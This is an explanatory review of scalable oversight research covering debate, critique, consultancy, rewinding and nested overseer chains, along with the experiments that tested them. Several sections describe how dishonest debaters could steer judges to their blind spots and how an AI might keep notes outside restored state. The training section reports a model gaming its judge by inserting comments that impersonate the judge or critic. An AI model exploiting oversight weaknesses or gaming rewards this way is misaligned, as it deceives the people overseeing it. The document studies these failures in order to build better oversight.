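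*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity between models with a correction for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. The measure is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the right answer an average probability of 0.8. If they were independent, they would agree by chance about 65.3% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability.

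Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without access to the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it on the same measure. Controlling for accuracy weakened the relation but did not eliminate it. One judge marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from an unrelated model, although the unrelated model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

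For oversight, similarity between the author and the judge may matter more than similarity between judges. Suppose an author and a judge each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the judge approves any answer it agrees with. The judge will approve a wrong answer on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, but on about 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

Similarity can also limit what a model learns from its overseer. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved most on tasks where their mistakes had originally differed from the weaker models' mistakes. These findings are correlations, because nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

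### Splitting a question into many small ones

A conclusion that depends on many answers can be wrong if any one of them is wrong. If a reviewer answers 100 leaf questions about a code change, each with an independent 1% chance of error, all the answers are right only about 37% of the time. To get them all right 95% of the time, the reviewer would need an error rate of at most about one in 2,000 questions.

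Voting on each leaf question solves this problem if the errors are random. With three independent answers per question, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and all 100 majority answers are right 97% of the time. This takes 300 answers instead of 100. If half of the original errors are systematic, so that all three reviewers repeat them, the chance that every majority answer is right is only about 60%.

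The rule for combining the answers matters just as much. If a safety claim needs a yes to all 100 questions, one error can reverse the conclusion. Li and colleagues' sensitivity measure penalises this kind of argument. If the claim needs only a majority, and the true answer to 60 of the questions is yes, reversing the conclusion takes at least ten errors. That happens less than once in a billion reviews if each answer has an independent 1% chance of error.

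Correlation between errors on the leaf questions helps the rule that needs every answer to be right and hurts the majority rule. Suppose the reviewer gets every answer wrong in one review out of 100 and every answer right in the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but all the answers are now right in 99% of reviews, compared with 37% when errors were independent. The majority rule, which was almost certain to give the right conclusion, now fails in one review out of 100.

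Another common design runs several checks in a row and rejects the claim if any check fails. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes each round by two error rates: how often the check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these are 20% and 5%. A false claim then survives one round at most 25% of the time and three independent rounds at most 1.6% of the time. But the human also has three chances to make a mistake on a sound claim, so the protocol could reject it up to 14% of the time. Extra rounds therefore suit decisions where a false approval does much more harm than a false rejection.

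### When a debater chooses the leaf question

A debate ends at a single leaf question, so the judge can put much more effort into it. If the reviewers use all 300 answers on that question, random error almost disappears.

Systematic error can become much worse, because the debaters influence which question the judge sees. Suppose the judge always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, and these questions occur at random among the leaves. A randomly chosen leaf would mislead the judge 1% of the time, but about 63% of arguments with 100 leaves contain at least one such question, and a dishonest debater who can recognise it has a reason to end the debate there. A dishonest Alice would put the flaw in her argument at a leaf the judge will wrongly accept, and a dishonest Bob would dispute a true leaf the judge will wrongly reject. Alice also chooses how to split her claim, so with training she might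 learn to create a misleading leaf in nearly every debate.

A designer could try to defend against this without knowing where the judge's errors are, assuming only that the judge is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, chooses a rule that marks up to a share ε of all questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors up to that size, including the judge's actual errors. However, she loses even when her claim is true if her best argument is fragile.

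The designer also has to choose the distribution of questions over which to measure ε. The natural distribution is the questions people ordinarily answer, while the induced distribution is the leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Suppose 40 of every 10,000 ordinary questions about code concern routines that can exit early, and a reviewer misjudges every such question. The reviewer's error rate on the natural distribution is 0.4%. If trained debaters end 60% of their debates on such questions, the error rate on the induced distribution is at least 60%.

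Neither distribution is fully satisfactory. With a broad natural distribution, Bob may have far too much power. The questions that bear on one change to the email service are a tiny share of all questions about code, so if he chooses his rule after seeing the change, he can mark every one of them and Alice can never win. With the induced distribution, the designer can sample the relevant questions from debate transcripts, but has to show that the judge is usually right on the questions that debaters have learned to seek out. Further training can also change which questions those are.

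Estimating ε is difficult too, because it requires better answers than the judge's. For some questions, a designer can get them by giving a team of experts more time. The designer can also raise ε until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lower it slightly. This gives the largest ε that doesn't block useful work, which may still be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

### What restoring a saved model can repair

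Bob also can't write out his marking rule in practice, because it covers far more questions than he could list. In cross-examination, the designer gets around this by saving a copy of Bob once he has seen the claim and using the copy as the rule. For each question, the designer asks the copy whether to mark it and then restores the copy to its saved state, so it can't adapt its answers to the course of the debate. Both debaters can take the copy's behaviour into account.

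The designer can check that the copy stays within the limit by testing it on random questions. If ε is 1%, about 10 marks in 1,000 questions would be acceptable, but 30 would be too many. This test takes none of the judge's time.

Cross-examination makes Bob's marks consistent and keeps them within the limit, but it doesn't help the designer choose the distribution or the value of ε. It also requires the copy to work out in advance how to treat every question that might come up. Bob could instead build the rule gradually as the debate proceeds, but the same question can appear in several branches of the argument, so there is no simple way to divide the limit among the branches.

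*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses saved states to check a single AI with no opponent. Like the earlier method of Chen and colleagues, this one is designed for robust computations, which tolerate a small share of wrong answers. The AI first works out the whole computation, including the answers it expects from the judge. The designer asks for one part of the computation, restores the AI to its state just after finishing it, and asks for another part. Because the AI has no memory of the earlier questions, it can't adjust its answers to fit one another, so the method doesn't need a cryptographic commitment.

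The number of questions the judge must answer is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't grow with the length of the computation. In a small experiment, Guan and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge for computations that call it up to 67 million times. Their method needed a median of about 76 calls. Checking was faster than running the computation directly only when the computation had more than about seven million calls, and the designer also has to process the computation's description once beforehand.

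An AI has less opportunity to exploit a systematic error under this method than in a debate, because the designer chooses at random which answers to check and the computation determines each question from the input and the earlier answers. But the guarantee fails if the judge's errors and the AI's undetected false entries together exceed the share of errors that the computation can tolerate. It also fails if the AI can keep notes anywhere that the designer doesn't restore, which would be hard to rule out for a model with access to files or other systems.

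### Chains of increasingly strong overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies "nested scalable oversight", a chain in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger system becomes trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the system the designer wants to use.

Elo ratings, a method from chess, measure the skill of the overseer and the system it oversees. If the overseer's rating is *E*ₒ and the system's is *E*ₛ, the overseer succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ)/400)). Equal ratings give a 50% chance of success, and an overseer 400 points behind succeeds about 9.1% of the time.

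Each model has a general rating, *g*, from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's comparisons of chatbot answers. It also has two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen system. Engels and colleagues relate each game rating to the general rating with this formula:

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α[max(0, *g* − *g*₁) − max(0, *g* − *g*₂)]

A model with a general rating below *g*₁ is too weak for the game, and its game rating stays at *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general rating adds α points to the game rating. Above *g*₂, the game rating stops rising. The formula fitted a simple counting game reasonably well, with some deviations among weaker models.

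The table shows how capability affected results in four oversight games. It also gives the estimated chance of successful oversight in each game when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability. Each estimate uses the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia, a party game with a hidden opponent | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
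| Debate before a judge | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code, an inspection of programs for hidden functions | Overseen systems improve much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulation of containing an AI | Overseers improve, overseen systems stay about the same | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart, and Engels and colleagues had to assume the fitted lines continue beyond that range. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and they acted as adversaries because the researchers prompted them to.

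### The best number of steps

Suppose both sides gain one game point for each general point. Let Δ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and let *A* be the overseer's advantage in the game over a system of equal general capability. If *n* equal steps cover the gap, each overseer is Δ/*n* − *A* points behind the system it oversees. Every step has to succeed, so if the steps are independent, the chain succeeds with this probability:

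*P*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*)

Adding a step makes every step easier, but it also adds another chance to fail. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Steps | Gap 400, no advantage | Gap 400, advantage 400 | Gap 1,200, advantage 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 75.1% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 40.2% | 83.1% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 11.9% | 75.5% |

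To find the best number of steps, treat *n* as continuous and set the derivative of *P* to zero. If *q* stands for the power of ten in the formula, this gives:

(*q*/(1 + *q*)) × (Δ ln 10)/(400*n*) = ln(1 + *q*)

When the overseer has a large advantage, *q* is very small, so *q*/(1 + *q*) and ln(1 + *q*) are both close to *q* and cancel. This leaves *n* = Δ ln 10/400, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,200 points, *n* is 6.9, and the best whole number of steps is 7.

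When the overseer has no advantage, or a negative one, the left side is smaller than the right for every *n*. Each added step lowers the chance of success, so a single step is best. Smaller steps don't help because the overseer succeeds at most half the time even against an equally capable system, and a longer chain multiplies more of these chances together. A small advantage may not be enough either. With a gap of 400 and an advantage of 100, one step succeeds about 15% of the time and two steps about 13%.

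In the actual games, the two sides improve at different rates, so the advantage changes along the chain. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers have a larger advantage, and the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, overseers start with an advantage but lose it as capability grows. Two steps are best for medium gaps and one step for larger ones. One step is also best if the first overseer is already above *g*₂, because a stronger overseer would be no better at the game.

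### What the independence assumption changes

Engels and colleagues multiply success rates from separate games, and acknowledge that dependence between steps could either compound errors or reduce them. If a chain has four steps that each fail 5% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chain fails about 18.5% of the time. The rate is 5% if the failures always coincide and 20% if they never do. Assuming independence is therefore at most slightly optimistic for a short chain of reliable steps, if each step's failure rate is right.

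Failure rates may change along the chain. A system can pass oversight with a small unnoticed flaw and then be a worse overseer than the experiments assumed. If the four failure rates are 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, the chain fails about 59% of the time. Measuring each step separately would miss such an increase, because every test would start with an overseer assumed to be trustworthy.

Shared errors do more harm when several overseers check the same system and any of them can stop it. If three overseers each miss 30% of dangerous actions, all three miss the same action 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they have identical blind spots. The growing similarity between capable models therefore particularly threatens the protection that backup overseers provide.

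A developer would also need a new chain for each generation of models, so even a low failure rate adds up. If each chain independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of getting through 14 generations without a failure is less than half.

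## Experiments with fixed models: does a debate beat a single critique or a plain verdict?

The accuracy figures in the formulas for panels and chains of overseers have to come from experiments. Most experiments so far use fixed models, which aren't trained on the judge's verdicts. The results therefore show how well a protocol separates right answers from wrong ones with the models as they are, but not what models would learn if the verdicts were used as rewards.

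### What a fair comparison needs

How good a debate looks depends on what the experimenters compare it with. Suppose a consultant persuades a judge of its answer 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. In assigned consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so the judge is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer, and if it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the judge is right 74% of the time. A debate in which the judge is right 70% of the time would beat assigned consultancy by 20 percentage points but lose to open consultancy by 4.

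The judge in this example would do better still by always accepting the consultant's answer, which is right 90% of the time. Trusting the model involves no oversight, but it is a useful baseline because a judge who is right less often than the model must be rejecting more right answers than wrong ones.

Accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves all 100 is 75% accurate, while one who approves 65 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is 80% accurate. Their scores differ by only five points, although the first judge catches none of the wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which averages a score for right answers and a score for wrong answers. Each score is twice the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the category, divided by the sum of the number the judge puts there and the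 number that belong there. Macro-F1 is 0.43 for the first judge and 0.73 for the second.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare protocols by the agent score difference, which is the difference between the rewards for arguing for the true answer and for the false one. This measure doesn't require an assumption about how often a consultant will choose to lie. They tried it on 100 school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a calculator for some of the advocates. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than a judge working alone, and also worse than showing the judge a single argument without any conversation. More persuasive advocates increased truth's advantage in debate but not in consultancy. The experiment was small, and the models lied because their prompts told them to, so its results depend on how well they imitate a dishonest model.

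A fair comparison also has to hold cost equal.

### Hidden texts and open tasks

Debate's first encouraging results came from reading tests in which the debaters had a long story and the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and short verified quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% under assigned consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used models as debaters and found that debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%.

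These gains are large partly because the judge doesn't have the story and mostly has to guess. An accurate quotation can therefore supply a decisive fact. A code reviewer, by contrast, has the whole change but finds it too long or difficult to check.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls. When only the debaters could read the text, judges did better with a debate than without one, but no better than judges who could read the text themselves. On tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, such as maths, code and logic, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Changing the number of turns or asking the judge to reason step by step had little effect.

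Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned an answer to defend, but they learned more from letting the models choose. A consultant was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent to argue the other side made judges slightly worse at accepting right choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones. This matters for training because a judge who believes every confident consultant will reward the model's existing mistakes.

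Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges were also at a disadvantage because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. If so, some of debate's weak results may be due to the judges having had little training with the format, and more might help.

### Which judges benefit from a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on tasks where the judge could see everything but often couldn't solve the problem alone. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A solution counted as right if it passed hidden tests or matched an exact answer.

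A stronger model wrote the answer, and a weaker model judged it. Under open consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer for two rounds. In the critique and debate protocols, a second copy of the stronger model acted as the critic. The table shows the changes in macro-F1 points and how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | Critique minus direct evaluation | Judges who checked: consultancy, then debate |
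|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 67%, 53% |

The gains for the first three pairs are statistically significant. The results for the other two are consistent with no effect, although gains of up to about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

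The protocols that helped also did much better than accepting every answer from the author, Opus 4.6, which solved 60.5% of the puzzles. The judge, Opus 4.5, was right 63% of the time alone and 80% with a critique.

Compared with consultancy, debate reduced wrong approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs, while wrong rejections changed by less than 3. But part of this reduction only undid harm from the author's one-sided defence under consultancy. Opus 4.5 wrongly approved 16.0% of answers under direct evaluation, 27.7% under consultancy and 18.5% after a debate. Debate's main improvement over direct evaluation was in wrong rejections, which fell from 21.0% to 0.8%. A designer who worries mostly about rewarding bad work would therefore see no benefit from debate over direct evaluation in this pair.

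The critic's lead over the judge working alone, measured in macro-F1, was the better predictor of whether debate helped. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better, and judges who saw its comments came within 3 points of the critic's own score. It failed in the gpt-oss pair, where the critic scored slightly below the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair, where the critic scored only 0.7 points higher. The stronger model in all five pairs was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage can't explain why debate failed in two.

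The original gap between judge and critic predicts the gain partly because of arithmetic. If the judge ends up about as good as the critic, its gain over direct evaluation has to be about as large as that gap. There were also only five pairs, and the three that benefited were the most capable, so general capability might explain the difference.

These results suggest another simple baseline, dropping the judge and accepting the critic's verdict. In the larger Qwen pair, the critic was wrong on 10.7% of problems, and the judge was wrong on 12.1% after the debate. The corresponding error rates were 9.2% and 8.3% for the Gemini pair, and about 22% and 19% for the Opus pair. The judge therefore improved accuracy only a little for Gemini and Opus, and lowered it for Qwen.

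Designers keep a judge because they don't fully trust the critic, but these experiments barely tested untrustworthy critics. The instructions for the programming tasks described a collaborative review in which the author and critic could both win, and a critic lost if it disputed an answer the judge considered correct. The results show how well a judge uses a mostly helpful critic, but not how well it would resist a deceptive one.

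### Checking an objection and summarising it

An accurate critic helps only if the judge uses the evidence. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning and classify how the judges reached their verdicts. In the three successful pairs, judges usually traced the program, tested a rule or worked out an answer themselves. In the other two, judges checked less after a critic had spoken, and often restated the arguments as if that verified them. No person has yet checked a sample of these classifications, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

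In one success, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number, *s*. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The program used *n* as the minimum for *s*, but the correct minimum is 2*n* − 1. With three nodes, for example, the smallest total is 5, because the root's subtree has size 3 and the two nodes directly below it have subtrees of size 1.

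Without a critic, the Qwen judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the program used the wrong minimum. The judge worked out the minimum for itself and then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a test that neither debater had run. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge correctly rejected it.

In one failure from the gpt-oss pair, a short program printed 4 for the input 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input but mistakenly said the program would print 0. The judge could have seen that the program was still wrong by tracing a few lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table that gave the program a nonexistent special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

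Critics also invented flaws, objecting to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming cases and at most 1.7% of logic puzzles. A false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that isn't running the program, but a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several visible examples.

### Errors in the answer key

Debate can look bad when the answer key is wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found a wrong-approval rate of 90% after debate, compared with 30% under direct evaluation. They traced the difference to unclear instructions and faulty tests. A later automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. One task's instructions defined a range as including both its start and end dates, but the test required one day fewer. Both debaters gave the natural answer, and the judge's approval of it counted as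 a mistake.

Maths questions create a different problem, because a model can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested recent olympiad problems to rule out memorised answers, but models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. If a critic exposes such a step and the judge rejects the answer, the experiment penalises the judge even though the flaw is real. The researchers suggest grading individual steps instead.

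### What the extra rounds and a stronger judge add

The later rounds of debate added almost nothing to the first critique. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. In the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but the verdicts were no better overall.

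The experiments with the larger Qwen pair compare the alternatives in the most detail. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in three setups. The costs are for the original setup and exclude writing the answer, which every protocol needs.

| Protocol | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | $0.016 |
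| Open consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | $0.035 |
| Critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | $0.021 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | $0.059 |

A critique cost about a third more than direct evaluation and produced much better verdicts. A full debate cost almost three times as much as a critique, but its verdicts were no better. The pattern was similar for the Opus pair, where a critique cost about $0.76 per puzzle and a full debate cost $1.55.

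Replacing the judge with the 122B model improved direct evaluation by 14 points, almost as much as adding a critic to the weaker judge. The critic still helped the stronger judge, but by less than 5 points. Any extra stage contributes less when a strong and trusted judge is available.

The simpler prompt also halved debate's advantage over consultancy, from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so about half of the original advantage came from a prompt that made the baseline worse. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the author's defence and make a detailed check. The researchers expected this to make verdicts more careful, but the weaker judge sometimes invented flaws in correct programs. In one case, it described damage from a line of code that couldn't run because of the line above it. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the difference fell to 1.9 points and was no longer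 significant.

However, simplifying the prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores under every protocol, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

Elasky and colleagues also tried giving consultancy more compute by adding a second consultant with its own answer. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. A second consultant was therefore a poor substitute for a critic. The comparisons don't show whether several votes from a judge working alone would match a critique using the same amount of compute.

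For a new kind of task, the researchers recommend testing the critic and the lone judge on a small set of cases with known answers, then reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks objections. Such a test is needed because success on code and logic may not carry over to work that is harder to check. When researchers used models to check AI research for sabotage, debate gave little or no gain over a lone judge.

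### Can a debate change a judge's mind?

Judges often have an opinion before a debate begins, and a useful debate should correct it when it is wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and several model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, including supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life.

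Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. People picked the statement they believed, once before reading the debate and once after, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under assigned consultancy, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement after debate is evidence that arguments can correct people, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and in groups that small, a nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy, 58.4%, was not significantly better than guessing.

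The model judges' results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The table gives their accuracy before and after debate. In the last column, half of the judges were prompted to hold a true general belief about the subject and the other half a false one.

| Judge | Without an assigned belief | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
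| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

GPT-5.2 was the only judge that improved significantly without an assigned belief, while only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly with one. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without an assigned belief. Debate therefore helps some model judges and harms others on the same questions.

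Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, which left little for a debate to add. Assigning the judges false beliefs created more errors to correct but made the results harder to interpret. The judges' prompt included instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

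Human judges who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model were right 57.6% of the time. Every model in the table did much better than that without a debate or an assigned belief, so for these questions, asking one of those models would have been quicker and more accurate than judging the debate.

Confident answers after a debate were still more likely to be right. Across the individual debate and group discussion conditions, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up 27.6% of the total. An overseer could accept these confident answers sooner and send the rest for further checks, although a quarter of those accepted would be wrong.

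### Adding more judges after the debate

When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers after the debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Both were significantly more accurate than votes taken before the debate, but most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Individuals were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so taking a majority added only about one point.

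Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. People who met in small groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% of the time after discussing it. When one person discussed the question with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Discussion among model judges could make them less accurate. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs were right 49.0% of the time after the debate, and requiring them to agree reduced this to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, 25.8% of correct minority judges abandoned their answer, while 17.7% of mistaken ones corrected theirs.

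Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered that of panels of seven copies of one model from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied panels also had different demographic descriptions in their prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the different models or the descriptions caused the improvement. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy under any protocol, as expected when judges share many of their errors.

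### When people know that the model is usually right

In practice, the person checking an answer often knows that the AI has a good record, which can make oversight look more effective than it is. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could question a model did better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed those conversations.

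On general-knowledge questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages at all. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one detects any of the model's mistakes. Its advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

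To test oversight without this advantage, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most participants couldn't answer. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. Showing people a short debate, with one argument for each answer, raised this to 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model alone.

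The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This is like giving a code reviewer a checklist written by the model that wrote the code.

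The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, and the difference was not significant. Neither group was more accurate than it would have been by simply accepting GPT-4's answers. The guided group did significantly worse in the first of two waves of participants, but this difference disappeared in the second.

People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research provided some useful evidence. But many people treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

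The guidance was partly to blame. Domain experts reviewed the suggestions for questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. Following a poor suggestion used up research time and could make people feel they had checked the answer thoroughly.

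Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of help and older models, so their results don't rule out that a full debate or a better critic would help. At the time, they knew of no published experiment in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. The experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't an example, because its consultant had to defend an assigned answer.

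## Experiments in which models are trained under the protocol

A judge that grades a fixed model well can still be a poor source of rewards, because training changes the answers the judge has to grade. Suppose a judge correctly grades 95% of ordinary maths solutions, but approves any solution containing the sentence "An independent checker has confirmed this result." If only one solution in 1,000 contains that sentence at first, the flaw hardly affects the judge's measured accuracy. But in training, any solution with the sentence gets full reward, so the model writes it more and more often, until every solution contains it and the judge approves them all, including the wrong ones.

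A judge whose verdicts are often wrong can still reward a model for solving problems correctly. Suppose a harsh judge approves 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and 70% of the solutions are right. Its verdicts are correct only 48% of the time, which is worse than approving everything. But a right solution still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the model gains by solving the problems correctly. The tests by Elasky and colleagues did not include training, and their accuracy figures can't be used to predict which of these cases would occur. A training experiment has to measure the accuracy of the model's answers separately from the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

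### Debate training on maths problems

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough test so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights they kept fixed. It could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so the experiment resembles a case where a developer uses an older model to train a newer one.

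The researchers compared three sources of reward. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution, and her reward is the share of the judge's votes in her favour. In the debate, Bob criticises the solution once before the vote, and his reward is the remaining share. In the third version, a program compares Alice's final answer with the known answer. This version serves only as a rough upper limit, because a judge is needed only when there is no answer key. The other two versions used the key only to measure results.

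One model plays both Alice and Bob under different prompts, and about half of each training batch goes to each role. Both players reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. The judge decides only whether Alice's final answer is correct.

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

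(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right answers that the judge approves and rejects, while *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong answers that it approves and rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 3 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.77. If the model then becomes more convincing without solving more problems, the judge might approve 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.66 to 0.92, but the coefficient would fall to 0.29.

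That is roughly what happened in the baseline. The judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

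In the debate, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems the models hadn't trained on.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate with one critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 1 |

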